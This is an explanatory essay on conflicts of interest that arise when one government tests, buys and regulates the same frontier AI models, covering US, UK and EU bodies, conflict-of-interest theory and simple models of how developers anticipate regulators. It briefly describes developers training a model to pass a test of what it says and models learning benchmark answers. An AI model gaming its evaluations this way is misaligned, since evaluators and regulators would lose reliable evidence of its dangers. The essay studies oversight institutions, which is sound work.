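# Conflicts of interest when a government tests, buys and regulates the same AI models

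## The government bodies that test, buy and regulate AI models

Governments test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, buy them for civil servants, soldiers and intelligence officers, and decide, or at least influence, whether the companies that build them may release them. Each of these is ordinary government work, but conflicts of interest arise when one government does all three with the same model. Its testers may then have reasons to want a particular result, and the company has reasons to please the testers that have little to do with safety. In 2026 the United States government did all three with the same handful of companies.

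### Frontier models and how governments test them

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, images and computer code until it can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability at the time, so a model can lose the label within months. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are the best known. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs one task. This breadth makes frontier models hard to assess, because testers have to allow for both a user who wants tax advice and one who wants a nerve agent.

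Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards before its release. The basic tool is the benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing unit, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Accuracy measures capability, while the share of dangerous questions answered measures safeguards, the training and filters a developer uses to try to prevent misuse.

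Evaluators also want to measure uplift, the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Uplift is closer to what worries a government, because a model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, is taking public comments on draft guidance until February 2027.

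How much testing an outsider can do alone depends on how the developer releases the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in this "open-weight" form in June 2026, and the US testing unit assessed it afterwards. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Nobody outside the company can test such a model before its release unless the company gives them access.

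Evaluators need more than early access to test a model well. A finished model will refuse many dangerous requests, but a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked that time, not what the model could do for a user who got around it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that they can test what Nextgov/FCW called the models' unmitigated capabilities in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. They also need the developer's technical staff to explain how the test version differs from the one customers will get and which faults the company already knows about. Companies that join the US government's voluntary review may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (a company's own attempts to make its model misbehave), according to the Congressional Research Service's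 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company can spoil an evaluation by answering these questions slowly or narrowly.

The developer has to accept a test that it cannot inspect. Models learn the answers to widely circulated benchmarks, as Scale's head of policy told FedScoop, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Some questions are presumably also secret because a good test of what a model knows about weapons has to include information about them.

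### What the evaluator, the customer and the regulator each ask

An evaluator assesses what the model can do and how safe it is, and its findings are good if they are accurate and relevant. A customer decides whether to buy the model and on what terms, including the price, the uses the seller forbids and the seller's power to switch the service off. A regulator decides whether the company may release the model, to whom and under what conditions.

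The same test result can matter differently to the bodies that test, buy and regulate AI models. Suppose a test finds that a model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software better than most human specialists. The evaluator records the result. An intelligence agency that buys software tools sees a reason to get the model, ideally before anyone else does. A regulator sees a reason to delay its release until the software's owners have fixed the flaws.

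### The United States

The government's main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News explained in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

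CAISI cannot compel companies to cooperate, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It made the first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), so CAISI had agreements with five developers.

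The terms of the 2026 agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and a taskforce of national security specialists from several agencies gives feedback. Staff of agencies that want to use a model may therefore help test it.

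CAISI has duties besides measurement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they include serving as industry's primary point of contact in the government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI also helps federal buyers. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles procurement for other agencies, evaluate models on USAi, a shared platform, as NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). Agencies use USAi to try out and adopt AI products. More than 25 were using it by June, Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*.

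A second tester is the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA leads the work on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and on a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to models that pass the benchmark's threshold. Three days later Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their professionals. So the NSA tests frontier models and is also among the agencies supposed to use them.

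The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which includes the NSA, takes part in the benchmarking. It is mainly a customer, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it can do more to a supplier than decline to buy.

The regulator's role is the least settled of the three in the United States. No federal statute requires companies to get permission before releasing a model, and the Congressional Research Service said the June 2026 order stopped short of licensing. But the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, administers export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. In 2026 the department imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although it seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Neither the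 federal government nor the companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has a respected body that tests frontier models but no regulator with power over their release. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements, much as CAISI does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. The Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that the committee wants Parliament to create a regulator, separate from the institute, with power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

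British testers' access to AI models depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the companies' home government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

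In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The department that houses the tester therefore now also has to get the civil service to use AI. Ministers combine the two jobs too. In the speech confirming the institute's testing, Narayan said that he and two colleagues would lead the urgent use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Internal exercises had already found more than 400 software flaws this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

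### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the formal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has been able to impose penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model for evaluation, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

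Developers of the most advanced models do not need a licence, but they must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, and they must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with companies and use its formal powers if those talks fail. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, some of them about safety, security and evaluations by outside experts, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. If a company provides insufficient information, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

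National governments and their armed forces buy AI models from suppliers they choose themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the AI Act for the AI systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Body | Belongs to | Tests models | Buys or uses models | Regulates release |
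|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | NIST, US Commerce Department | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No, but helps federal buyers evaluate | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | US Commerce Department | No | Not its task | Yes, through export controls |
| NSA | US Department of Defense | Yes, classified cyber tests | Yes | No formal power |
| Pentagon | US government | Shares in the NSA's benchmarking | Yes | No formal power |
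| UK AISI | UK Cabinet Office | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Not its task | No |
| Cabinet Office | UK government | Through UK AISI | Yes, leads civil service adoption | No |
| AI Office | European Commission | Yes, and can request access | Not its task | Yes, under the AI Act |

### One office with two roles, or two offices under one leader

A single office can have more than one of these roles. The NSA tests models and is one of the agencies due to use them. The AI Office evaluates models and penalizes the companies that make them. The same managers then set priorities for both jobs, and staff can hardly forget in one job what they learn in the other.

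Roles can also be split between offices that answer to the same political leader. CAISI's evaluators and the officials who administer export controls are separate groups, but both work for the commerce secretary. UK AISI and the civil servants who promote AI adoption both answer to the ministers in charge of the Cabinet Office. In these cases the staff may never meet, and any pressure comes from their shared leaders through appointments and instructions. A stricter division between the offices would not stop that pressure, and it can leave the regulator unaware of what the testers found.

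A government can move from the looser arrangement towards the tighter one without changing any law. In 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office shares in the NSA's benchmarking work. He had also taken part in the White House discussions about Mythos, Transformer noted.

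Suppose a small American developer has just finished training its best model. CAISI is testing it, and the company's investors will not put in more money without a good result. The Pentagon is negotiating a contract worth a third of the company's revenue for next year. Half of its other customers are abroad, so it also needs the Commerce Department not to impose export controls on the model. The company's engineers then notice what looks like a scoring error by CAISI that makes the model seem more dangerous than it is. Complaining would mean starting a dispute with one part of the government while waiting for decisions from two others.

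## Why one body in several roles has a conflict of interest

The engineers who noticed the scoring error cannot find out why CAISI made it. It may be an ordinary mistake, or someone may have checked the result less carefully than usual because a bad score would help the Pentagon in its price negotiations. The government has a conflict of interest either way, because the term describes the evaluator's situation, whether or not that situation influenced anyone.

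### Primary and secondary interests

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). In his account, a primary interest is the purpose a professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the integrity of research. A secondary interest is anything else that could influence how a person carries out the role, such as money, promotion or the wish to do a friend a favour. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgment about the primary one. For an evaluator of AI models, the primary interest is an accurate and relevant finding.

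Most secondary interests are respectable. Researchers have to earn a living, and an intelligence agency ought to want good software. These interests become a problem when they get more weight in a decision than they should. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, stresses that the conflict is the risk of this happening, so it exists whether or not the secondary interest ever influences anyone. For example, a judge whose sister is on trial has a conflict of interest even if the verdict is right.

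Professionals with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their motives or the quality of their decisions. The National Academies explained why neither is practical. A clinical trial involves many small judgments, such as which patients to enrol or how to analyse the results. Reviewing them all would be intrusive and still would not reveal why the researcher made them. The people affected by a decision usually cannot tell whether it was right, and experts may be able to tell only after the harm is done. Both problems arise in AI testing. A developer cannot inspect the secret questions in a government test, and if the government wrongly clears a model, the mistake may become apparent only when somebody misuses it.

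A conflict of interest is worse when undue influence is more likely or could do more harm. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The possible harm depends on the value of the primary interest, the number of people a bad decision would affect, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Evaluators of frontier models have a lot of discretion because methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled and there are few standard procedures. Millions of people may use the model afterwards, and if the results are classified, hardly anyone outside the government can review them.

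### Conflicts that belong to an institution

CAISI's staff do not earn a commission when the Pentagon buys a model, so they would not break rules about private finances. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) extends the same medical committee's definition to organisations. A university that owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when its researchers test that company's drug, even if none of the researchers owns shares.

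Institutions find their own conflicts of interest harder to manage than personal ones. In a large university, no single office may know about all the patents, shares and gifts that could matter. The senior officers who would have to review a conflict may also benefit from it indirectly, since their reputations and jobs depend partly on the institution's finances. The committee therefore wanted the governing body to oversee these conflicts. Rule-makers had paid less attention to them than to personal conflicts. The US Public Health Service deliberately left institutional conflicts out of its 1995 regulations, and when the Association of American Medical Colleges later surveyed its members, only 38% of those that replied had a policy on their own financial interests.

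The Institute of Medicine was mainly concerned with money. A government agency may instead want a new capability, a stronger position in a negotiation or the president's approval, none of which appears on a financial disclosure form. Independent review is also difficult here. A developer who thinks CAISI has been unfair might complain to the commerce secretary, but the secretary is also responsible for export controls.

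### What agencies with several missions neglect

Officials can neglect part of their work without wanting to. The legal scholar Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) predicted that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with goals that are easier to measure. Congress gives the agency several tasks and rewards or punishes it through budgets, hearings and the scope of its powers, but Congress can reward only the results it can see. If work on a hard-to-measure task makes the other tasks harder, time spent on it reduces the results that Congress sees.

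Monitoring draws even a hard-working agency that shares Congress's aims towards whatever Congress can count. Congress has to monitor because it cannot know that the agency shares its aims. If it knew, it could reward the agency generously and leave it alone. One of Biber's examples is the Food and Drug Administration, which has to be careful about new drugs and also approve them quickly.

An agency that wants to use the AI models it evaluates is prone to neglect accurate evaluation, because the benefits are hard to measure and thorough testing delays the purchase. Officials can count the contracts they have signed, the offices that use a model and the days a review took, but they can hardly count the harm they have prevented. If evaluators put the chance of a disaster at 12% and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the estimate was good.

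The economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole reached a similar result by modelling officials' careers in *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999). Officials seldom get a bonus for good work, but a reputation for ability helps them get their next job. In the economists' model, having several missions weakens this incentive, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing. If an evaluator spends three more weeks on an AI model's safeguards, a future employer may not be able to tell whether the evaluator is a diligent tester or a slow buyer, so the extra work does less for the evaluator's career.

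*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants could make an effort at two tasks, and effort at one reduced the chance of success at the other. Participants made both efforts significantly less often when one person had both tasks than when two people had one each. An official who must look for a model's faults and also get it into use by a deadline is in a similar position to the person with both tasks.

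*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) covers a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. The analysis suggests this is largely because their staff have to support and restrain the same people or companies at the same time. Staff in such agencies are also less certain how their work relates to the agency's goals. CAISI's staff could easily have this difficulty, since they are the main government contact for the companies whose models they test.

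The obvious remedy is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* treats the division of tasks into jobs as an important way to control incentives. Factory workers who are paid for each item they produce have little reason to look after the machines, but the factory can give maintenance to someone else. Dividing the tasks works less well when they depend on each other. In the formal model of *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), competing missions harm an agency's performance, yet one agency can still do better than two if the tasks require coordination. Coordination also becomes more important in the cases where confusion about goals does the most damage. For example, a tester who never meets intelligence analysts may not know which of an AI model's errors would mislead them.

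None of these studies concerns AI testers, and Biber warned that the theory is based on private firms, which can adjust rewards much more finely than governments can. The studies suggest that an agency with both jobs will tend to do the less measurable one worse, but they do not show how much worse.

### Corruption, capture and developer-paid evaluation

An official who sells a decision for private gain is corrupt. When a gift has actually distorted someone's judgment, the National Academies treat that as a different kind of offence, which calls for different procedures. Conflict-of-interest rules apply earlier, before anyone has done anything wrong.

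A government that tests, buys and regulates AI models may be too lenient with a company whose model it wants, or too harsh on a company with which it is in a dispute. This differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate and is too lenient with it. The industry as a whole may have no influence over a government with these conflicts.

When a developer pays for its own evaluation, the evaluator has a reason to please the developer because it needs the money. Medical societies have a similar problem with drug companies. According to the Institute of Medicine, the American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its 2006–2007 budget to come from the pharmaceutical industry, and calculated that refusing all industry money would add about $600 to each member's annual dues. If the evaluator is part of a government that also buys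 and regulates AI models, the developer has a reason to please it too.

### A worked example with lenient and severe evaluators

Suppose one body tests a model and decides whether the company may release it. The model is dangerous with probability p. Release brings the public a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, so the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL. An evaluator with no other interests should clear the model when this value is above zero, which happens when p is below B/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

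Now suppose the evaluator's agency also wants to use the model and would gain an extra benefit of 1 if it is safe. The evaluator counts a total benefit of 2, so the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%. A model with a 15% probability of danger would pass, although releasing it has an expected value of −0.5 for everyone else.

A dispute has the opposite effect. Suppose the agency is arguing with the company over contract terms, and withholding approval would improve the agency's bargaining position by an amount worth 0.5. The agency then gains from release only if release is worth more than 0.5. The expected value of release is 1 − 10p, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, so the threshold falls to 5%. The agency would hold back a model with a 7% probability of danger, and the public would lose a release worth 0.3.

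| The evaluator's interests | Clears release when p is below | Model with p = 7% | Model with p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate finding only | 10% | Cleared | Held back |
| Also wants to use the model | About 18% | Cleared | Cleared |
| Also gains by withholding approval | 5% | Held back | Held back |

All three evaluators would clear a model with a 2% probability of danger and hold back one with a 40% probability, so sensible decisions in easy cases are weak evidence that an evaluator is impartial. The close cases are the ones that matter, and in those people can give plausible reasons for several different choices, as the National Academies observed about medicine.

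The two interests can also cancel out. If the agency wants the model and would gain 0.9 by withholding approval, its threshold is (2 − 0.9)/11, or 10%. An outsider looking only at its decisions would find nothing wrong. Once the company gave in and signed the contract, the agency would gain nothing by withholding approval, and its threshold would rise to 18%.

Many evaluators, including CAISI, report on a model and leave the decision to others, but they can still affect the decision through their choice of tests. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of enabling a major cyberattack and, independently, a 7% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. The chance of at least one is almost 13%, above the 10% threshold. An agency that wants the model for cyber operations, and employs mostly cyber specialists, might test only its cyber capabilities and report 6%. Every figure in the report would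 be accurate, and the model would pass. An agency in a dispute with a company might instead keep testing the company's weakest area until it found something serious.

### Whether a government has a single public interest

Some would say that a government's roles cannot conflict because all of them serve the public. On this view, a better tool for an intelligence agency makes the country safer, so the extra benefit of 1 in the example is a public benefit like any other, and 18% is the correct threshold.

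This may well be right about the release decision, but it doesn't mean evaluators should take the benefit into account when they estimate the danger. Suppose the honest estimate is 20%. A minister who openly counts the benefit to intelligence should refuse release, because 20% is still above 18%. But if the evaluators have already allowed for that benefit by reporting 15%, the minister will approve the release, unknowingly counting the benefit twice.

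The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which someone has two duties and neither clearly comes first. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease, for example, may have to choose between keeping the patient's secret and protecting other people. A president who weighs better intelligence against a safer release also has a conflict of obligation. The same two aims can create a conflict of interest for the government's testers, because accuracy comes first in their role.

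In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered a public-spirited secondary interest. The mayor of Monroeville, a village in Ohio, had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic convictions in his court. The mayor kept none of the money, which went to the village. But he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied 37% to 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. Justice William Brennan, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that the driver had not had an impartial judge. Under a test from a 1927 case, it was enough that the mayor's position offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge".

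The village's interest seems to have affected the charges as well as the verdicts. Its police chief testified that whenever he had a choice, he charged suspects under a village ordinance rather than state law. Fines under the ordinance went to the village, while fines under state law went to the county. Even if the mayor had judged every case fairly, people would still have faced different charges because the village needed money.

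The village's lawyers pointed out that the driver could have had a new trial in another court. Brennan replied that the driver had a right to a neutral judge the first time. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, dissented and would have looked at each case separately. He wrote that the mayor had no direct financial stake, and that the court could strike down the whole system only if it assumed that mayors would often disregard their oaths. This is a serious objection, since a general rule also removes honest officials from a job they might do well. However, case-by-case review requires finding out why an official made a particular decision, which is usually impossible.

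The majority did not object to every combination of roles. It distinguished an earlier case in which a commission and a manager ran the city, and the mayor had little executive power and a connection with the city's finances too remote to matter. The ruling is about criminal trials and does not bind software testers, but the distinction is useful for them too. An NSA evaluator whose own agency is waiting to use a model has a closer connection with the purchase than a CAISI evaluator, whose unit only advises federal buyers.

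### Whether a buyer has the best reason to test honestly

A government that is about to run a model on its own networks will suffer if the model is faulty, so it seems to have a better reason to find any faults than an evaluator who loses nothing by being wrong. Companies inspect the goods they buy for the same reason, and people don't usually consider that a conflict of interest.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that the agency still gains an extra benefit of 1 from a safe model but also suffers an extra loss K from a dangerous one. Its threshold is 2/(11 + K). If K is 4, the threshold is about 13%, so the agency is still too lenient. If K is 9, the threshold is 10%, the same as for an evaluator with no other interests. If K is 20, the threshold is about 6%, so the agency is too strict. The honest-buyer argument therefore works only if the agency's own loss is large enough compared with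 its benefit.

An agency that buys a model has a strong reason to test for faults that would hurt the agency itself, such as leaking secret files or inventing facts. As a buyer, it has less reason to test whether the model would help a stranger plan a poisoning, because the victims would have nothing to do with the agency and it could still use its own copy safely. Decisions about public release are largely about this second kind of danger.

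Suppose a hospital tests a surgical robot it is thinking of buying. It wants to avoid injured patients and lawsuits, so its managers have good reason to trust the result. The health ministry then asks the same hospital to decide whether rival hospitals in the city may buy the robot. If the robot is excellent, the hospital can attract more patients by being the only one that has it, so it may conclude that the robot is safe only for surgeons with the special training its own surgeons have. But if it has already bought ten robots and needs the manufacturer to stay in business, it may approve the robot for everyone too easily.

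The hospital's original test could also be honest but unsuitable for its rivals. It used experienced surgeons, with a large intensive care unit nearby. A small hospital with neither needs to know what happens when something goes wrong while a tired surgeon is using the robot at night. A buyer has no reason to pay to test conditions it doesn't face.

In Belgium, a state body, the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT), ran the telephone network, sold telephones and decided which of its competitors' telephones people could connect. It took a retailer to court for selling cheap, unapproved telephones without telling customers that they could not connect them. The Belgian court asked the European Court of Justice whether European law allowed one body both to sell telephones and to approve its competitors' telephones. Darmon (1989), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, advised the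 judges that this combination did not in itself break the rules on the free movement of goods, because a network operator had a legitimate reason to check the equipment that people connected to its network. He thought a court should look at how such a body used its power, as the judges had done when the French postal authorities repeatedly refused to approve British franking machines without good reason. He also said that a company had to be able to challenge a refusal in a court that could examine the technical reasons for it.

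In *Procureur du Roi v Lagauche and others* (1993), a case about radio equipment, the European Court of Justice held that the free-movement rules allowed a public body to approve equipment as long as companies could challenge its decisions in court. A newer European directive on competition was stricter and did not let a state ban equipment for lacking approval from a public undertaking active in the same market.

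## How firms anticipate what a regulator wants

Anticipatory compliance occurs when a firm adjusts to what it expects an authority to want before it receives any order or request. Many companies change whatever they think an authority would object to, which leaves them with no refusal to challenge in court.

The firm first infers what the authority wants. It can draw on speeches, appointments, past decisions and the authority's treatment of rivals. It then estimates how much it would lose by displeasing the authority. That depends on the authority's leverage, meaning its power to harm the firm, or withhold benefits from it, outside the evaluation. The firm adjusts to the authority's preferences if it expects to lose less by adjusting than by displeasing the authority.

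The small developer whose engineers spotted an error in CAISI's scoring could do this in an afternoon. Suppose it expects $30 million in revenue next year from the Pentagon and another $30 million from customers abroad. Its managers guess that a complaint would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the Pentagon contract and 5 points to the chance of export controls that cut off the foreign customers. The expected cost of complaining is then $4.5 million: $3 million in Pentagon revenue and $1.5 million in foreign revenue. If a corrected score would bring in only $2 million of extra sales, the company keeps quiet. It would complain if the government bought nothing and controlled no exports, because the complaint would then cost it nothing.

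Nobody threatened the company in this example. The managers may even have misjudged CAISI, whose staff might have been glad to correct the mistake. An authority can therefore lead firms to comply in advance with preferences it doesn't have, and officials who want criticism may never learn why they get so little.

### Influence without instructions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" (*Constitutional Government and Politics*, 1937) holds that people who depend on somebody's approval consider that person's likely reaction before they act. The person may therefore influence them without doing anything, which makes counting open conflicts a risky way to measure power. If ministers drop every bill that parliament would reject, parliament will approve every bill it sees, and a researcher who counts rejections will conclude that parliament is powerless.

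*Reputation and Power* (2010), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, is a detailed history of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to control medicines. Companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, which Carpenter called gatekeeping power. They therefore plan years of trials around what they think the agency will accept. He also described a conceptual power. The FDA helped to define what counts as an effective drug and how a clinical trial proceeds, so companies use its ideas even for drugs it has never seen. Much of this power depends on the FDA's reputation, since a company that believes the reviewers are expert and strict will prepare for a strict review.

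Carpenter had earlier worked out part of the mathematics with Michael Ting in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, a firm knows more than the regulator about how good its drug is. The firm can run up to two trials, and the regulator sees the results. At each stage the firm can submit the drug for approval, run another trial or give up. Trials and submissions cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm, which would sell a drug that is only slightly effective.

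Suppose a drug's quality is its chance of succeeding in a trial, and the regulator wants at least 35%. Firms with promising drugs privately estimate their quality at 33%, while firms with weak drugs estimate 17%. One successful trial raises these estimates to 43% and 29%, so only the promising drugs now meet the standard. But the regulator sees the same successful trial in both cases.

If the regulator approved every drug with one success, every firm with a weak drug and a lucky trial would submit it. In one equilibrium of the model, the regulator therefore rejects some of these submissions at random. This makes submitting risky enough that some firms with weak drugs run another trial instead. With these invented numbers, and if promising drugs are fairly rare, 45% of the drugs submitted after one success are promising and the rest are weak. The average quality of these submissions is exactly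 35%. The regulator deters firms from submitting the worst drugs, but it cannot screen out the ones just below its standard.

Carpenter and Ting also had data on 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people. The companies eventually submitted 2,789 (16.7%) of them to the FDA and abandoned the rest or left them unresolved, so anyone who studied only the FDA's decisions would miss five drugs out of six. But the 16.7% figure doesn't measure anticipation, because companies would drop drugs that don't work or that they can no longer afford to develop even if the FDA did not exist.

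The paper's statistical tests concern the FDA's mistakes. For drugs from large firms, the model predicts that bad approvals become rarer as the firm gains experience if the drug took a long time to develop, and more common if it was developed quickly. The data supported the first prediction. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, a one-standard-deviation increase in the firm's experience was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in the share that later left the market in at least one other rich country. The evidence for the second prediction was weak. The predicted increase was statistically significant in only one of the two datasets, and there only in a group of 18 drugs. The tests cover only approved drugs and do not show what the firms expected the FDA to do.

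### How leverage moves effort away from hidden safety work

Anticipation can also change how a firm divides its effort. Suppose an AI developer has 100 engineer-weeks left before a release, which count as one unit of effort. It spends a share s on safety work that outsiders cannot see, such as looking for faults that no known test covers. It spends the remaining share, m, on matching the authority's visible preferences. That might mean writing the reports officials like to read, or training the model to pass a test of what it says. The developer chooses the split that maximises

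a√s + g√m, where s + m = 1.

Here a is the firm's own gain from real safety, through fewer accidents and lawsuits, and g is its gain from pleasing the authority. Because of the square roots, each extra week spent on a task adds less than the one before, so the firm always does some of both.

At the best split, a little more effort is worth the same on either task. Its value is a/(2√s) for hidden safety and g/(2√m) for matching. Setting these equal gives m/s = g²/a², and because the two shares add up to one,

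m = g²/(a² + g²).

Suppose a is 1. If the authority only publishes test results, g might be 0.5, and the developer spends 20% of its effort on matching. If the authority is also negotiating a contract with the developer and g rises to 1, that share rises to 50%. Hidden safety work then falls from 80 engineer-weeks to 50, even though the AI model is no less dangerous and no official has asked for the change.

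| What depends on the authority's goodwill | g | Effort on matching | Effort on hidden safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published test result | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| A test result and a contract | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A test result, a contract and permission to export | 1.5 | 69% | 31% |

The test result and the contract each add 0.5 to g, but the test result alone moves 20% of the developer's effort, and adding the contract moves another 30%. An agency that knows its tests have had little effect on a firm's priorities could therefore underestimate how much those priorities will shift when the government also becomes a customer.

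The result depends heavily on assuming that total effort is fixed. Suppose instead that the developer can hire as many engineers as it likes, at a cost of 0.5 per unit of effort. It then does one unit of hidden safety work whatever the value of g. When g rises from 0.5 to 1, matching grows from 0.25 units to 1, which may waste money but takes nobody away from safety work. The leading developers have plenty of money, so this version may describe them better over several years. In the last weeks before a release, when they cannot find more people who know the model well, the assumption of fixed effort seems more realistic.

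### When anticipation does good

A driver who slows down because there might be a speed camera is complying in anticipation, which makes the road safer for everybody else. Anticipation does good when what the authority wants is also what makes people safer. It also spares the authority from inspecting everything.

The effort model can show how closely the preference has to track safety for the contract to help. Let t be the real safety produced by a unit of matching, relative to a unit of the firm's own hidden work. Total safety is then s + tm. If t is 0.5 and the firm divides its effort as in the table, adding the contract reduces total safety from 0.9 to 0.75. If t is 1.5, because the authority knows about dangers the firm has missed, the contract increases total safety from 1.1 to 1.25. With fixed effort, more leverage helps only when t is above 1. If the firm can hire more people, any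 t above zero is enough.

A value above 1 is plausible for some risks. The NSA studies how foreign states break into computer networks, so it may know better than a developer which of a model's cyber capabilities matter most. But the government may also want a lower price or fewer restrictions on its use of the model. Anticipating those wishes makes nobody safer, but a developer may find them easier to guess than the contents of a classified test.

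Firms often know roughly what an authority wants but not how much of it would be enough. Suppose a developer loses $1 million in sales for each percentage point of chemistry questions that its model refuses to answer, and displeasing the authority would cost it $100 million. If the authority announced that it wanted models to refuse 50% of such questions, the developer would refuse 50%. But if the authority only called for responsible behaviour, the developer might think the required level was equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Going from 50% to 51% would then cost $1 million but reduce the chance of falling short by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5 million. The same is true of every further point up to 60%, so the developer would refuse 60%, the strictest level it considers possible.

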